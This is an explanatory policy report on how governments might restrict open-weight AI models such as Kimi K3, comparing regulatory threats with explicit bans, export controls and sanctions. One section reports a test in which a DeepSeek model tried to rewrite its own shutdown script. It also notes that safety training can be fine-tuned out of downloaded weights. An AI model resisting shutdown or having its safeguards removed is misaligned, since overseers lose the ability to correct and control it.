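# Restricting open-weight AI: regulatory threats versus explicit limits on frontier models

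## What are open weights, and in what two ways can governments restrict them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, stays on its provider's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). Meta helped popularise open weights for language models with its Llama release in 2023, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, and Chinese developers have since become among the most important suppliers. Governments now have to decide whether to let developers publish the most capable open-weight models, and whether to let companies and public agencies use them.

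The release of Kimi K3 set off the current dispute in Washington over open weights, because the model came close to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and anyone could get a copy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Lawfare reported that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the American frontier models. Scientific American reported that, on Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 mostly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but trailed Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5. Within days of the announcement, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions. K3 is no longer the company's best model. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial exams, already includes a successor of the same size, Kimi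 K3.1 Pro.

### What a downloaded copy allows

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs text through the model, compares the output with what it should have been, and slightly adjusts the weights. The final weights hold most of what the model has learned, so anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

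Few individuals will run K3 at home because of the hardware it requires. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters at any one step, according to NVIDIA, which reduces the amount of calculation, but a machine still has to store all 2.8 trillion. Most people who use K3 outside Moonshot's own service will rent access from a company that has downloaded it, and seven such companies were already offering it on 27 July.

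Open weights also provide less than open source, although politicians and journalists often use the terms interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chatbots and APIs, to downloadable weights, and finally to releases that include the training data and code and don't restrict use. K3 is at the downloadable-weights level. Its licence requires businesses that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes 20 million dollars in twelve months.

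Even so, a downloaded copy gives its holder several things that a hosted model does not:

- **Privacy.** A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines and send no data to the developer.
- **Modification.** The holder can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, or compress it, or merge it with another. All of this costs far less than training a model from nothing. Some hosted providers sell fine-tuning too, but on their own servers and under their own rules.
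- **Inspection.** Researchers can study the numbers themselves as well as the answers.
- **Permanence.** A provider can change or retire a hosted model at any time. The holder of a copy can keep one version and rerun it indefinitely, a difference that *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) gives as a reason for including an open model in a survey experiment.

### Removing safeguards, and why nobody can recall a release

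A commercial chatbot has two layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and providers run filters on their servers that check what goes in and what comes out. Providers can also monitor accounts and close them. Someone who downloads the model gets the trained refusals, which are part of the weights, but not the filters or the monitoring. That person can then retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing.

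*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test that shows how much a provider's server-side guardrails can affect a model's behaviour. The research organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the guardrails and in 12% with them. The test measured the model's own conduct, so it is only indirect evidence about misuse. But it does show that results from a hosted product can be a poor guide to how the same model behaves once downloaded. On misuse itself, the think tank CEPA reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it easy to get past the cybersecurity safeguards on Chinese open models.

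Hosted models are vulnerable too, because people can "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts. But a provider that discovers a jailbreak can fix it for everybody the same day, which the developer of an open model cannot do. Researchers have tried to build protection into the weights themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models trained on data with harmful material removed resisted later tampering ten times better than models with defences added after training, though this may also weaken useful abilities. OpenAI reported that deliberately corrupted versions of its open models did not reach its threshold for high capability. It remains unclear whether such methods hold up against determined attackers outside a laboratory.

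A model is hard to withdraw once its weights are public. Websites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete the files, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove the copies people already have. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of the French company Mistral. It released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls distribution.

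Some critics think people make too much of the fact that releasing weights is irreversible. A contributor to Tech Policy Press argues that most people would still need a platform like Hugging Face to get the weights of an outlawed model, or a cloud company like Amazon or Google to run it, and that American law reaches all of these companies. On this view, the hard problem is servers and companies abroad. The argument is stronger for K3 than for a small model that fits on a laptop, because large models depend more on commercial data centres, as NTIA had already observed. Restricting these companies would make a published model harder for most people to use, but copies would still exist, and a well-funded group with its own servers could keep using one.

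### Marginal risk

In deciding whether to restrict an open model, most analysts consider its marginal risk, the harm its release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The fact that a model could help a criminal is not enough to settle the question, because almost any capable tool can do harm. NTIA broke marginal risk into three conditions. The risk from the open model must exceed the risk from similar models with closed weights, the risk from other technology, including search engines and weaker AI models, and, where the proposal is to restrict publication, the risk from weights that are already public.

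A new open model that can find flaws in web server software would add little risk if anyone could already get the same help from a hosted chatbot, free hacking tools, or last year's open model. Restricting the new model can remove a marginal risk only if it offers more help than all three.

DeepSeek has adopted a version of this test as company policy. Under rules it published on 3 December 2026, approval to host a model no longer includes approval to publish its weights. The company compares each candidate with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. A candidate weaker than the strongest open-weight model in one of these areas goes through standard procedures. One that equals or beats that model needs testing without guardrails and approval from an ethics committee, and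 one that matches the leading closed models faces the strictest review.

DeepSeek's test has a weakness common to all tests of this sort. If the company holds a model back because it is stronger than anything public, and a competitor then publishes something stronger still, DeepSeek's model drops into the lowest tier even though it hasn't changed. Bengio and colleagues raise the general problem that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal. NTIA likewise warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

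Marginal risk is also hard to measure early enough to act on. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a capability is dangerous may come only after somebody has released a model that has it. In 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and it recommended monitoring.

### What is restricted, and how

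People who argue over "banning open models" often have different measures in mind. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such, and that officials were discussing Chinese models, most of which happen to be open. At about the same time, Anthropic and Nvidia publicly opposed blanket bans on open weights (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026).

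A government can restrict the publishing of weights, or it can restrict who may use a model and for what. A limit on publishing has to take effect before the release, and it binds only developers within the government's reach, so Washington could not have ordered Moonshot to keep K3 private. A limit on use can come at any time. The provider of a hosted model can enforce it by closing accounts, but for a downloaded model the government has to act against hosts and users.

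The other distinction is the form a restriction takes. A government can issue a binding rule or order, or it can leave firms uncertain by making threats and informal requests that have no settled legal content. Either form can apply to either object, so there are four combinations.

| | Unsettled: threat or request | Stated: rule or order |
|---|---|---|
| **Publishing weights** | US officials weigh sanctions on Moonshot after it publishes K3 (July 2026) | China requires registration before certain AI technology, including large models, goes abroad (October 2026, draft rules) |
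| **Using a model** | US government asks OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners (June 2026) | US Commerce Department bars foreigners from two Anthropic models (June 2026) |

The threats against Chinese models included placing Moonshot on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that cannot receive controlled goods or technology without a licence. Officials also considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Hosting liability fits more than one category, because a host both distributes a model and lets people use it.

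A statute that requires approval before a developer publishes weights would be the clearest example of a stated rule on publishing. In 2024 NTIA considered something close to this, government review and approval of model licences before release. The nearest case in practice is China's draft revision of its export catalogue, which is not a statute. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies and told exporters to register certain transfers from that day. Access through apps and APIs is exempt, as is technology already in the public domain, so the controls apply to transfers of the model itself. Open-source technology gets an automatic licence, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed registration, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared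 to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). However, the draft prohibits the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

Both examples in the lower row involve hosted models. On 26 June OpenAI said it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. No published rule required the delay. The other example was an explicit order that named its targets. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026).

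An explicit order can still rest on vague criteria. The Chinese draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and models whose capability is in the global top ten. A developer can check the first two against its own records, but it cannot know whether its model is in the top ten until someone decides which tests count, and the ranking may change when a competitor releases a new model. The White House's voluntary review of new models has a similar problem. It covers closed "state-of-the-art" systems but, as Tech Brew pointed out, does not make clear what that means. An order that only names two models gives the maker of a third no threshold to plan around. A threat, by contrast, can identify its target exactly and leave uncertain only whether the government will impose the penalty.

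Opinion on restricting open models is divided, even among closed-model laboratories. Companies that build on open models want access to the Chinese ones. Just Security reported that 179 AI companies signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict them, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that developers cannot revoke or update a published model, yet the company opposes blanket bans. Although OpenAI joined the letter, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, has favoured official guidance that would make Chinese open models a regulatory risk. Security officials are alarmed by K3's combination of strong coding, free downloads and weak guardrails. Safety researchers such as Bengio and colleagues want developers to test, before release, what a model can do once somebody has removed its protections. Third countries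 mostly want to avoid being shut out. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asks in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* for "responsible openness" of models and fair access to computing power and data.

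## How can a threat of regulation hold back open models without a rule?

Days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, OpenAI's Dean Ball, earlier an architect of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, posted six observations about it on X. The fifth described how the US government could discourage companies from using Chinese open models without banning them. People have since argued about whether Ball was predicting this policy or calling for it.

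In a post that the newsletter writer thezvi reprinted in full in *On Kimi K3*, Ball guessed that the administration would come to see "regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models as its best strategy. Regulatory risk is the expected cost to a firm of rules or penalties that do not yet exist or whose reach is unclear. Agencies could create it with soft law, which is nonbinding guidance and warnings. Ball's hypothetical example was a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors in Chinese models. Such warnings "needn't be that well justified", he wrote, so long as regulated enterprises backed off. But he thought too much risk would scare the largest cloud companies out of hosting the models, and startups would then turn to "sketchier providers".

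The passage is worded as a prediction, beginning "I would guess" and ending "I'd assume they will do some version of this". Earlier in the same post, Ball said he might be fine with open release at K3's level of marginal risk, which would be odd in a call for restrictions. Over the following weekend he denied recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). But the middle of the passage reads like instructions, down to how much pressure to apply. thezvi, who is sympathetic to Ball, called it a prediction that was also "a subtle hint as to how to do it", which seems about right.

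Some coverage omitted that Ball was guessing. *OpenAI Executive Demands Barriers for Chinese Model Kimi K3* reported that he had advocated deliberate uncertainty. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that he had argued for it, then retracted the claim after criticism from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the investor Martin Casado.

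David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied that "weaponizing regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool should be completely unacceptable". Sacks wants the government to deal with AI risks through narrowly targeted measures, and suspects the leading closed laboratories of using regulation to get rid of open competitors. Ball answered that the discouragement had already started. Five federal departments, NASA and Congress had blocked their own staff from using Chinese AI, he said, and regulated firms had understood that they should avoid it too. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, objected that Congress had restricted only some uses of DeepSeek's models, by statute and with waivers. Both could be right, because a bank may treat a rule that binds only government employees as a sign of what its own regulator is likely to think.

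### What officials considered, threatened and decided

Officials had been discussing measures against Chinese models well before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, relying on unnamed sources, described four that they considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department thought about putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the listed companies.
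- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber director's office considered a public advisory on threats from Chinese laboratories.
- The White House considered an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have turned its supply-chain security powers on Chinese open models.

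Of the four, only the advisory would have been soft law of the kind Ball described. The other three would have been explicit restrictions, and they became threats when people learned of them.

According to Axios, officials who worried about stifling innovation killed all four proposals, but the Entity List proposal may only have been put on hold. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, and that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of the same Reuters story, dates the panel's approval to 2025. For a lawyer estimating the odds of a ban, an approved listing that is on hold is more worrying than a rejected one.

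The threats became public over Moonshot's K3 model. On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training it on Fable's outputs. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations could follow, according to Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). But the White House also defended open models. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" and objected only to the covert, industrial kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

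The distinction makes sense as policy towards developers, but it gave little guidance to an American company already running K3. The company had not distilled anything, but could not tell whether a penalty on Moonshot would cut it off from later versions or the cloud service where it rented the model. Stout points out that the alleged wrongdoing involved fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, not publishing weights.

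Commentators disagreed about what would happen next. Lawfare judged that the administration's internal debate was over and that the Chinese laboratories had lost it. Politico, as relayed by Shopifreaks, reported that Commerce would not move soon. Politico's report has been more accurate so far. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed no open-weight developer over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on the subject.

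The government did take several narrower steps. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the order's release date as 24 July, two days after Bessent's warning. The public learned of it only on 20 October, when the government printed it in the Federal Register. Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also records this delay. The order does not cover private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026).

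In September three agencies published something close to the advisory that officials had dropped the year before. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Its three immediate recommendations are for American AI companies, which should detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence. Still, lawyers for a company that uses Qwen or Kimi now have to take account of a federal document accusing its supplier of large-scale extraction from American firms.

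In October the government also sanctioned five Chinese firms over stolen technology, though none was among the six developers. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) records the action, and an Associated Press story, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), links the firms to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets. The case shows that the administration will use a sanctions law against Chinese AI firms over intellectual property, which makes Bessent's threat easier to believe. A month later Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from reaching advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule restricts access to computing power for training but does not restrict published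 weights. The White House's voluntary review of new models apparently doesn't cover published weights either, according to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026).

By late 2026, binding federal restrictions on using Chinese open models applied only within the government and to its suppliers, while for everyone else there were accusations and threats.

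### From a warning to a company's decision

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful activity because they fear punishment or a later ban. The term comes from American free-speech law. Someone who goes ahead with a lawful act bears the whole penalty if officials later decide against it, but often receives only part of the benefit. When the law is unclear, cautious people avoid even things it may allow, so a vague threat can deter more than whoever makes it would have the power to forbid.

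The imbalance is often worse inside a company. A compliance officer who approves a Chinese model will get the blame if the government bans it. The savings appear in another department's budget, so the officer loses nothing by refusing.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the Section 1260H list, is an example of soft pressure. It has limited direct force but can influence companies two or three contracts away from the government. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as mainly a disclosure requirement that may precede action by other agencies. Lawyers at another firm, Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), report in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* that the latest update added 65 entities. They warn of several risks for government contractors, the contractors' vendors, and even companies that share a lobbying firm with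 a listed business.

A company's legal department is usually the first to respond to a threat of regulation on open models. It has to find out which models the company's products contain and who made them, which ComplexDiscovery says is becoming part of ordinary due diligence. It may also have to prepare for questions from Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the Select Committee on the CCP, sought documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, about their use of Chinese models. Answering such requests costs money and attracts attention even when a company has broken no law. Just Security lists appearances before hostile congressional committees among the government's informal means of pressure.

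Suppliers then face the same pressure through procurement. Because the DHS order covers third-party products developed with DeepSeek, a software company with federal customers has to keep DeepSeek out of whatever it sells them. Maintaining a second version for private customers is often not worth the effort, so the restriction can spread to buyers the order does not mention. Those buyers may start asking their own suppliers the same questions.

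Startup investors consider what would happen to a product if its model became unusable, and may ask for a change before they invest. Their interests differ. OpenAI and Anthropic took more than 60% of all venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Investors with shares in either company would lose from cheap open competition, while those whose companies build on Kimi or Qwen would gain from it.

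The role of insurers is the most speculative part of this chain. A company that insures against data breaches could ask where a client's models come from, charge more if they are Chinese, or exclude them from coverage. It could do this because it suspected that a court or regulator might later call their use careless, even without a finding that the models are unsafe.

Cloud hosts matter more than any single user because if a host removes K3, all its customers lose access through it, including those who thought a ban unlikely. The 2025 proposal on host liability would have applied to these hosts, and thezvi considered it a de facto ban on cloud companies offering the models. A host earns a thin margin on each customer's use and would have been liable for breaches it could not fully control, so most would probably have stopped offering the models.

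thezvi doubted that officials needed to do anything to discourage the use of Chinese models, because established companies that work with government or critical infrastructure already have reasons not to be seen using them.

### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented, to show how a firm might turn a threat into a decision. Suppose an open model saves a company $1 million a year compared with a hosted American one. If the government suddenly banned the model, an emergency replacement would cost the company $3 million more than a planned one. Assume too that a ban would come at the end of the year, so that the company keeps that year's saving. If *p* is the probability of a ban that the company's managers have in mind, the expected gain from keeping the model for a year, in millions of dollars, is

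1 − 3*p*

If the managers put the probability of a sudden ban at 25%, the company has an expected gain of $250,000 and keeps using the model. At 40%, it has an expected loss of $200,000 and stops. The break-even probability is one third, which is the yearly saving divided by the cost of a sudden ban. Officials can therefore make the company drop the model without banning it, by raising the managers' estimate from 25% to 40%. If the ban came on the first day of the year, the company would also lose the saving, and the break-even probability would fall to 25%.

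The same division gives very different answers for different users:

| User (invented figures) | Yearly saving | Cost of a sudden ban | Leaves if the yearly chance of a ban exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company above | $1 million | $3 million | 33% |
| A bank that also fears its regulator | $1 million | $8 million | 12.5% |
| A company that can swap models easily | $1 million | $1.25 million | 80% |
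| A hobbyist | $300 | $100 | No probability is high enough |

The bank drops the Chinese model long before the others do, which agrees with Ball's guess that soft law would work on regulated enterprises first. The company that can swap models easily hardly reacts. This suggests that a threat may lead some firms to rebuild their software so they can change models quickly, and to keep using the Chinese model in the meantime. After Ball's post, cloudmagazin (2026) similarly advised cloud teams to treat a model's origin as an operational risk and account for it, without rejecting open models outright.

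Individuals have no compliance department, and a person who loses one model can download another. Companies abroad are mostly outside the reach of an American ban, although those with American customers or investors risk losing them. Criminals already risk prison for their attacks, so the possibility of their software becoming illegal adds almost no deterrent. In late September and early October 2026, South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered a series of breaches. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. American warnings and restrictions had by then targeted DeepSeek for months.

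### Exposure, and signs of retreat

A threat of regulation can only change behaviour where people use the models. The House Homeland Security Committee's 2026 report found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concluded that Chinese open models had caught up with or passed their rivals in worldwide adoption.

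CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports that 16% to 24% of startups pitching to the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz used Chinese models. The widely repeated figure of 80% comes from reports of a remark by Casado, a partner at the firm. He later explained that he meant 80% of the startups using open models, which were 20% to 30% of the total. The startups using Chinese models are still a large group, and these young companies have little money to spend on rebuilding a product.

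Fortune (2026) reported data from the payments company Ramp on its customers' AI spending. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. The figure includes American open models and leaves out companies that run their own copies. The data also end in July, when the threats began, so they can't show the threats' effect. In November, the House committee wrote that American businesses were "increasingly adopting" Chinese models, which doesn't suggest that businesses were rushing to drop them. But the committee's investigation began in April, so some of its evidence may predate the threats, and it may have had reason to emphasize adoption because it was arguing for action.

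Nearly 200 startups and the startup investor Y Combinator wrote to President Trump and two senior officials asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to The Next Web. Newcomer, which counts more than 200 startups and investors, reports that they feared paying far higher prices if the Chinese models became unavailable. The letters show that companies took the threat seriously, but are weak evidence of a chilling effect because a company that lobbies to keep a model has usually not given it up.

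A clearer case of a developer holding back models under legal uncertainty comes from Europe. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute with European regulators was mainly about whether privacy law let it train on users' public posts. When Llama 3.2 came out that September, the licence withheld the multimodal models from individuals living in the EU and companies based there, but left the text-only models available. European law had not prohibited the release, but Meta could not tell how regulators would apply existing rules.

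Meta had reason to blame regulation, since it was campaigning for looser rules at the time, so its stated motive deserves some caution. The case also differs from K3 because Moonshot is outside Washington's reach and has little to fear from an American agency when it publishes weights. Threats from Washington can discourage American companies from hosting or using a Chinese model. A threat can stop publication only when the developer has a business to protect in the jurisdiction making it, as Meta did in Europe.

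### Threats weighed against rules

Threats have advantages for a government. Bessent issued his warning in a single post, whereas a binding rule needs a legal basis and usually months of drafting. Officials can also quietly drop a threat when diplomacy requires it, as they did with the approved listing of DeepSeek. While they decide, downloads stay lawful, so students, researchers and small companies can keep using the models.

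There is also a reasonable security argument for relying on a threat. Suppose officials suspect that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors but cannot prove it. A backdoor would do the most damage at banks and power companies, and the calculation shows that regulated companies are also the quickest to stop using the models. A modest regulatory risk might therefore remove the models from the most sensitive places without affecting everyone else. This is roughly the "happy middle ground" that Ball described.

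Threats are also hard to fight in court, because American courts generally review agencies' final decisions, and a remark that sanctions are under consideration isn't one. But courts have sometimes acted against informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island scheme in which a state commission sent book distributors warning notices about books it considered objectionable, without formally banning them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it let a lawsuit proceed against a New York official accused of using regulatory guidance and private pressure to make insurers drop the National Rifle Association. The method in Ball's post is very similar. Both cases were about free speech, however, and how far they would protect model weights is unsettled.

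The security argument is weak because threats mainly deter the users who most fear a regulator, and that fear is only loosely related to how dangerous their use is. A bank that runs K3 on an isolated machine to summarise old contracts may drop it, while a careless software startup that gives it access to customer data keeps it. Warnings that "needn't be that well justified" also make later ones less useful. If an agency later finds a real backdoor, companies will have to work out whether to take its bulletin more seriously than earlier ones.

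Threats also come without exemptions, so companies have no waiver to apply for. The 2026 law on DeepSeek permits waivers, according to Michael, and the DHS order lets agencies request exceptions and excludes national security systems. The Atlantic Council asked how a ban on Chinese models would treat an American company running one on its own servers, a version improved by an American startup, or a derivative later hosted in Europe. The drafters of a rule can be made to answer such questions, but under a threat each company has to decide for itself, and cautious ones assume the widest reading. Written orders can also give poor notice, though, as almost three months passed before the public could read the DHS order.

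Stout objects that regulatory risk is protectionism without the burden of proof. To bring a trade case against China for dumping models below cost, Washington would need evidence of underpricing and of injury to American industry. Stout doubts that the accusation would hold up, because a company that gives its models away has no obvious way to raise prices later and recover its losses. The House Homeland Security Committee disagrees. It says the money-making phase has begun, and points to new licences, such as K3's, that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committee has a point about future versions, but a company can keep using an older model under its original terms. Threatening regulation lets officials act as if they had already won this dispute, without the evidence about prices and losses that a trade case would require.

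Discouraging Chinese models also helps the companies that sell the alternatives, whoever proposed the policy. One source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies had brought the administration ideas for banning open-source models every three to five months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not taken part in any conversation with officials about banning Chinese open models, and Anthropic says it has never called for a blanket ban on open weights. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) asked whether this support was genuine. Either way, many companies that leave Kimi or Qwen will end up buying from OpenAI or Anthropic. The administration would like them to choose American open models, but Axios described the strong American options as limited. An open letter on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026) warned that concentrating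 AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure. Even if officials withdrew the threat, a company that had rebuilt its product around a hosted model would have to pay again to switch back.

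## What would an explicit ban or licence cover, and could it be enforced?

A binding rule has to specify which acts it covers. A ban forbids an act outright, while a licensing law forbids it unless the government gives permission. Either could apply to training a model, publishing its weights, hosting it, using it in a business, or keeping a copy. The number of people who would have to obey grows along that list, from a few laboratories to anyone able to store the weights.

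### Five possible targets

Few organisations can train a frontier model, because training takes thousands of specialised chips, and a government can find the data centres on its own territory. A rule on training also takes effect before there are any weights to copy. But an open model does not differ from a hosted one during training, so the rule could hardly stop one without the other. Meta, for example, offers Muse Spark 1.1 only as a hosted model and plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, as MacCarthy notes. The rule would also miss people who fine-tune existing models, and it would affect foreign laboratories only so far as Washington can cut off their chips. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill that would restrict training by limiting data centres. Proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, it would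 halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that meets several conditions, including government approval of AI products before release.

A rule on publishing binds the developer. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI would almost certainly obey, because each has far more to lose by breaking the rule than to gain by giving a model away, but Moonshot, a Chinese company, would not have to. Weights can also leak. In 2023 somebody put the weights of Meta's first Llama model on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta announced it for approved researchers.

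Hosts such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies are easy to find because they advertise what they offer. The American ones would comply, but ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, would not have to, and neither would clouds in countries without a similar rule. Even in the United States, many cloud companies rent out bare chips and usually don't know which model a customer has loaded. To enforce the rule there, the government would have to make these companies inspect customers' work or require customers to declare what they are running.

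A ban on business use would work best on companies that already answer to auditors and regulators. Banks and federal contractors would obey. So would most large companies, because too many employees would know about a violation. A ten-person startup running K3 on its own server would be harder to catch. Investigators would depend mostly on informants and on lawsuits that forced companies to open their records.

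Private possession would be the hardest to police. Nobody has a full list of who holds a copy of a given model, and police would normally need a warrant to search a computer for one. Even so, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban the import of AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Read literally, the ban would have applied to a student downloading DeepSeek. Congress has not passed the bill.

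### Why export controls mostly miss published weights

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations determine which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States. They exclude most published software and technology, and posting something on a website open to everybody counts as publishing it. A company that needs a licence to send unpublished weights to one foreign customer may therefore be able to avoid the requirement by publishing them.

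Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hosted models are one possible chokepoint, but lawyers dispute whether letting a foreigner use one counts as an export. The June order on Anthropic's models raised this question.

Commerce wrote the export-control exclusion for published material and can narrow it. It already controls some published encryption software and, since 2020, certain files that a machine can use to make gun parts. It could add the weights of powerful models, and American developers would then need permission to publish them. Hugging Face might have to stop sending copies abroad from American servers, but this would not affect downloads inside the United States. Just Security also objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check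 who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department chose not to control open weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted published weights, however powerful. It also exempted closed models weaker than the strongest open one, since restricting those would have achieved little. *The Open Weight Paradox* points to a further exemption for fine-tuned versions of open models, which it reckons covered virtually all of them. Commerce said it exempted published weights because the benefits of letting developers publish "currently outweigh the risks". That left room for later controls, but the Trump administration began withdrawing the whole rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had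 to comply with most of it.

The Entity List belongs to the same body of law. Stout is right on the law that listing a company like Moonshot would not stop downloads of its models, although Axios reported that a listing would cut off access to them. A listing restricts what others may send to the listed company, and a person in Ohio who downloads Moonshot's K3 is receiving something. The rules contain no general ban on buying from a listed company or taking what it gives away.

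After Commerce listed Huawei in 2019, Google stopped supplying its own apps and services for new Huawei phones, but Huawei could still use the open-source core of Android because Google had published it. A listing would make American chips and unpublished software harder for Moonshot to get. An American customer might also need a licence to send Moonshot proprietary code while fixing a fault. Axios could still prove right in practice if nervous cloud companies dropped the models, though the listing wouldn't require them to.

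### Sanctions, supply-chain orders and the exemption for information

Treasury sanctions go further than the Entity List because they can bar Americans from all dealings with a company. If Moonshot were sanctioned, an American host could no longer pay it for the separate agreement that K3's licence requires for larger businesses. Most sanctions of this kind rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

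The president may not use that law to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Congress listed publications, films, photographs, compact discs and news feeds as examples, but did not limit the exemption to them. No court has decided whether it covers model weights. Like the listed items, weights are a recording that anyone can copy, and people use them mainly to produce text. But they also perform tasks, as a spreadsheet program does, and Treasury has treated some software exports as outside the exemption. Treasury also excludes material that does not yet exist, so a contract with Moonshot to build a custom model probably would not qualify even if K3's weights did.

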